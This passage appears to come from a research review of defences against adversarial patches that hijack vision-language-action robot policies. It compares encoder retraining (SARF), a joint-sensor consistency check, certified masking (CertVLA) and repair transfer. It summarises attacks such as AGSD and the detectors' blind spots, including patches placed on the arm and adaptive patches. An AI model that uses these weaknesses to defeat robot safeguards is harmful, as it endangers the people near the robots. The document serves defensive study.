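A policy can also resist one kind of patch and fail under another. *Structure-Aware Robust Fine-Tuning* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2026), a separate paper from the same group, introduced an attack called AGSD. It draws the attention of the tokens that produce the robot's action towards the patch, and disturbs the image tokens and their match with the instruction. This requires the policy's language model, so AGSD isn't a pure embedding-level attack. OpenVLA with Xu's repair still failed 96.6% of the time under AGSD.

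Their own repair, SARF, also changes only the vision encoder and uses a frozen copy of the original policy as a reference. It minimises three losses:

- The feature loss keeps each image token pointing in the same direction as the reference token.
- The attention loss makes the action tokens spread their attention over the image as they do in the reference. If the reference gives the arm 60% of the attention and the patched policy gives the patch 70%, this loss is large.
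- The geometry loss preserves the similarities between pairs of image tokens, with more weight on the squares that the instruction's words attend to.

With SARF, OpenVLA's average failure rate under AGSD was 28.6%, even though Zhang, Yin and colleagues remade the patch against the repaired policy. The rate was 23.5% on clean images and 24.6% with a noise patch, so the remade patch did little more harm than random pixels. Most of the protection comes from the attention loss. Removing it raised the failure rate under AGSD on Spatial from 17.0% to 87.5%.

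This is the best result for any encoder repair, but the evidence is narrow. The only patch remade against SARF was AGSD, which targets the same attention that SARF trains the policy to protect. The other patches tested, UADA, UPA and EDPA, might do more harm if they were also remade against SARF. The repair was tested only on OpenVLA, and according to the paper, using it on a policy with a flow-based action head would first require identifying the equivalent attention.

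The comparison with Xu's repair is also questionable. The SARF paper probably copied Xu's failure rates for clean images, noise patches and the three older attacks, since all 20 match to the decimal. On the Goal suite under EDPA, OpenVLA with Xu's repair failed 73.9% of the time in the SARF paper but 39.6% in the group's later paper, while SARF's rate was 25.4% in both. SARF's lead there may therefore be 14 points instead of 48. Under AGSD, its lead is about 70 points in both papers.

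Physical tests on a PiPER robot arm also support SARF. Zhang, Yin and colleagues ran three tasks (pick and place, opening a drawer and stacking) with 100 trials per task per condition. The original policy succeeded in 72.0% of trials without a patch and 23.0% with a printed AGSD patch. With the same patch, Xu's repair raised success to 40.7% and SARF raised it to 65.0%. The results table has no noise patch, so we can't tell how much of the original policy's drop came from the patch's optimisation, but the difference between the two repairs is too large to be chance.

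### Checking the image against the joints

A patch can change the encoder's output about the robot's arm, but it can't change the readings from the arm's joint sensors. Wang, Li and Xu use those readings to check the encoder in four steps, without changing any weights.

1. From the joint positions, the manufacturer's 3D shapes and the camera's calibration, the defence works out which image squares should show the wrist, palm and gripper.
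2. It makes a map of robot-likeness from the image tokens, like the maps in which patches appeared as phantom arms. Each square gets a share of the total.
3. It measures how far the robot-like squares lie from the expected ones. A distance above a fixed threshold raises an alarm.
4. After an alarm, it searches for the squares that contribute most to the mismatch and stops the encoder's other tokens from attending to them. It adds more squares until the distance falls below the threshold or it reaches a limit.

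The distance in step 3 is

$$D = \sqrt{\sum_k \pi_k\, d_k^2}$$

where $\pi_k$ is the share of square $k$ and $d_k$ is its distance to the nearest square where the robot should be. If 99% of the robot-likeness falls on the expected squares and 1% lies two squares away, $D$ is √(0.01 × 4) = 0.2. If a patch ten squares away attracts 10% of it, $D$ is √(0.1 × 100), or about 3.2. Squaring the distances makes even a weak phantom arm stand out if it is far from the real one.

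Wang, Li and Xu set the threshold without any examples of attacks, choosing it so that fewer than 5% of clean frames with random noise patches raised an alarm. At that threshold, the check caught 97.8% of attacked frames on OpenVLA and 93.8% on π0, with false alarms on 1.7% and 0.9% of clean frames. The detection score (1 is perfect) averaged between 0.986 and 0.999 for the patch attacks on both policies. For a second robot arm, which most other detectors barely picked up, it was 0.974 on OpenVLA and 0.950 on π0. Changes in lighting and background hardly affected these results.

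The table shows how often the robots then succeeded at their tasks, in percent, averaged over the four suites. Each average covers 400 attempts.

| Image | OpenVLA, no defence | OpenVLA, defence | π0, no defence | π0, defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 68 | 68 | 92 | 92 |
| EDPA patch | 0 | 62 | 82 | 92 |
| VLA-Hijack patch | 2 | 62 | 21 | 89 |
| Second robot arm | 4 | 60 | 45 | 83 |

The defence restores most of the lost performance and doesn't measurably reduce performance on clean images, even though an occasional false alarm hides a few squares. In the real-robot test with the yellow duck, the defence raised successes under a UPA patch from 5 to 16 out of 20, and the alarm went off in every attacked trial.

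When Wang, Li and Xu gave the attacker full knowledge of the check, the patches that avoided detection lost most of their effect.

They also note that the check would miss an attack that changed how the policy sees an object without disturbing how it sees the robot. They expect such attacks to need detailed knowledge of the task and so to transfer less well. But the OAPA patches transferred well and often disrupted only the second of two object movements, so they may have left the policy's view of its own arm largely intact. Nobody has reported running the check on these patches.

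The defence may also miss patches on the arm itself, because it never hides squares where it expects the robot, and a phantom arm on those squares adds nothing to the distance. Wang, Li and Xu found that detection was still good for patches one or more squares away from the arm, but they did not test patches on top of it. DRIFT patches, which cover the gripper in the wrist view, are a natural next test.

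The check also depends on accurate camera calibration. Rotating the viewpoint by 5 degrees caused a mismatch, which the check detected with a score of about 0.95 on both policies. This could help find a camera that has been knocked out of place, but the defence would then hide squares that have nothing wrong with them.

### Masks that come with a guarantee

All these defences work against the attacks that someone has tried. CertVLA, from Lu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *CertVLA*, gives a guarantee that holds for any patch up to a chosen size, whatever its colours and however the attacker made it. (Lu also led the work on UPA-RFAS.)

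The defence uses a set of square masks, arranged so that at least one completely covers the patch wherever it is. Because the patch's location is unknown, the defence hides part of the image with a first mask and records the policy's movement, then adds each mask in the set as a second mask, one at a time, and records the movement again. If all of these movements are close enough to the movement under the first mask alone, the robot carries out that first movement. Otherwise, the defence tries another first mask.

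Suppose the movement is a single number, and the policy gives 0.50 under the first mask. Adding the second masks gives values between 0.48 and 0.53. These are all within the tolerance of 0.05, so the defence accepts 0.50. One of the second masks must have hidden the patch, and under that mask the policy gives the same value as it would on a clean image with the same masks. The accepted movement is therefore within 0.05 of one that the attacker couldn't influence. If the first mask had missed the patch and the patch had pushed the movement to 0.90, the second mask that covers the patch would have brought it back to about 0.50, and the defence would have rejected 0.90.

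Lu, Peng and colleagues set the tolerance separately for each pair of masks, because hiding the gripper changes the movement more than hiding a corner of the table. They calibrated the overall threshold on clean attempts so that at least half of future clean attempts should pass at every step. A stricter threshold would make the guarantee more precise but certify fewer attempts.

The guarantee covers only the robot's movements. It guarantees success only if every attempt with movements this close to the masked clean ones completes the task, which is an assumption about the policy. The patch must also fit inside the chosen size in each camera view. In one series of tests that size was 38 pixels, smaller than the usual 50-pixel patch, and success fell as the chosen size increased.

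In simulation, under UADA-type and UPA-RFAS patches, OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in 94% of attempts and the defence certified all of those successes. π0 succeeded in 83.5% of attempts and π0.5 in 90.8%, but only 61.8% and 76.5%, respectively, were both successful and certified. OpenVLA succeeded in 94%, with 82.5% both successful and certified. The 94% is higher than its usual success rate on clean images because Lu, Peng and colleagues had first fine-tuned it to cope with masks. The real-robot evidence is very limited. With a patch in view, π0.5 succeeded in 4 of 10 trials without the defence and 6 of 10 with it, a difference that could easily be chance, and only 3 of the 10 defended trials were certified.

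CertVLA's other drawback is the amount of computation it needs. With 64 masks, one of the set sizes tested, a single accepted movement takes at least 66 runs of the policy: one on the whole image, one with the first mask and 64 with a second mask added. At OpenVLA's speed of about six movements a second, that would take 11 seconds if done one after another. Running them in parallel would be faster, and a policy that outputs several movements at once needs fewer decisions.

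### Cost against evidence

| Defence | Training needed | Extra work while the robot runs | Guarantee | Real-robot success under attack, without and with the defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xu's retraining | Encoder | None | None | 23.0% and 40.7% |
| SARF | Encoder, using the policy's attention | None | None | 23.0% and 65.0% |
| Sensor check | None, but needs clean frames and a calibrated camera | A check on each frame, more after an alarm | None | 5 and 16 of 20 |
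| CertVLA | None for most policies | Dozens of policy runs per decision | Movement stays close to one the patch can't influence | 4 and 6 of 10 |

The real-robot results come from different robots, policies and attacks, so only the first two rows are comparable with each other.

Retraining adds the least computation over a robot's lifetime, since the repaired policy runs exactly as fast as before. The sensor check is the easiest to add to a finished policy, but it needs more computation after an alarm, when it runs the encoder forwards and backwards on 16 noisy copies of the image to find the suspect squares, and runs it again each time it hides another square. Wang, Li and Xu call the method lightweight but report no timings. RECLAIM, another defence that leaves the policy unchanged, shows how much such methods can slow a robot. It tries edits to suspicious parts of the image and keeps those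 that free the policy's attention. Zhu, Guo and colleagues (2026) report in *RECLAIM* that it raised OpenVLA's success rate under UADA from 0% to 52.9%, but took an average of 0.55 seconds to decide at each step, about three times as long as OpenVLA normally needs for a movement.

A developer could combine retraining with the sensor check, because they fail in different ways. A patch that changes how the policy perceives an object might pass the check but work less well against the retrained encoder, while a remade patch that fools the encoder might still create a phantom arm that the check detects. Nobody seems to have tested the combination. The check's reference values would have to come from the retrained encoder.

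### One repair for many policies

Because many policies use the same public encoder, the publisher of SigLIP or DINOv2 could release one hardened copy for new policies to start from. But that copy wouldn't help policies that already exist. Their developers have retrained the encoder on robot data, and their language models and action heads expect the retrained encoder's output, so replacing it with a hardened public one would probably break the policy. Xu's formula has the same limitation, because its reference $E_0$ is the encoder of one particular policy.

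New policies could start from the hardened encoder, but further training on robot data would change it. Its resistance to patches could fade, as DINOv2's ability to estimate depth did inside OpenVLA, because ordinary robot training doesn't reward that resistance. Hardening the public encoder also couldn't remove a weakness that a policy learns later from robot data.

A repair can carry over between closely related policies. Zhang, Yang and colleagues subtracted an encoder's weights before repair from its weights after repair, then added the difference to the encoder of another policy. Both policies were versions of OpenVLA-OFT, each trained on its own LIBERO suite. The receiving policy had no adversarial training. The table shows its success rates in percent, with EDPA patches on both cameras.

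| Repair | Goal, old patches | Goal, remade patches | Long, old patches | Long, remade patches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.2 | 22.2 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| Copied from the Spatial policy | 87.2 | 72.6 | 68.6 | 34.6 |
| Combined from the Spatial and Object policies | 95.4 | 81.2 | 79.4 | 46.6 |
| Made for the policy itself | 96.2 | 85.4 | 85.2 | 43.8 |

The combined repair worked about as well against remade patches as one made for the policy itself. The changes to the Spatial and Object encoders were nearly perpendicular (cosine 0.09), so their average was shorter than either, just as the average of (1, 0) and (0, 1) has a length of only 0.71. Zhang, Yang and colleagues therefore lengthened the average to match the typical length of the original changes, which raised success against remade patches on Goal from 61.4% to 81.2%. In physical trials on the PiPER arm, their transferred repairs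 raised average success under printed patches from 20.3% to 45.8%.

This works because the encoders have the same layout and started from the same weights, so weight changes made to one can sensibly be added to another. The group also tested transfer among versions of OpenVLA and among versions of π0, but not between the two families. Both families contain a descendant of SigLIP, so that part of a repair might in principle carry over, but their copies have since trained on different data. A transferred repair also covers only the attacks that the original did. On the Goal suite, OpenVLA with Xu's repair succeeded in just 2.8% of attempts under AGSD, and there is no reason to expect another policy to do better with the same weight changes.

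The publisher of a base policy, such as OpenVLA or π0, is therefore better placed to help than the publisher of SigLIP. It could release a repair with the weights, and companies that fine-tune that base could add the repair to their own versions afterward, provided they keep the encoder's layout. They would need to test the result with adversarial patches made against their own finished policy.

If many policies used the same repair, attackers would also have a common target, much as the resistant encoders in question-answering systems turned out to share weak points. An attacker could download the published repair, add it to the public base model and make patches on the result. The tests with remade patches cover only attackers who have the exact weights. Nobody has measured how well patches made on a repaired base model would work on private policies with the same repair.

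A simpler experiment would be to fine-tune a repaired OpenVLA-OFT on new tasks without any patches, then attack it with newly made patches to see whether the repair survived. Until someone does this, a company that fine-tunes a repaired policy should assume it has to repeat the repair. The sensor check also needs updating after fine-tuning, because its reference values describe one version of the encoder, but recomputing them takes only clean frames and no retraining.
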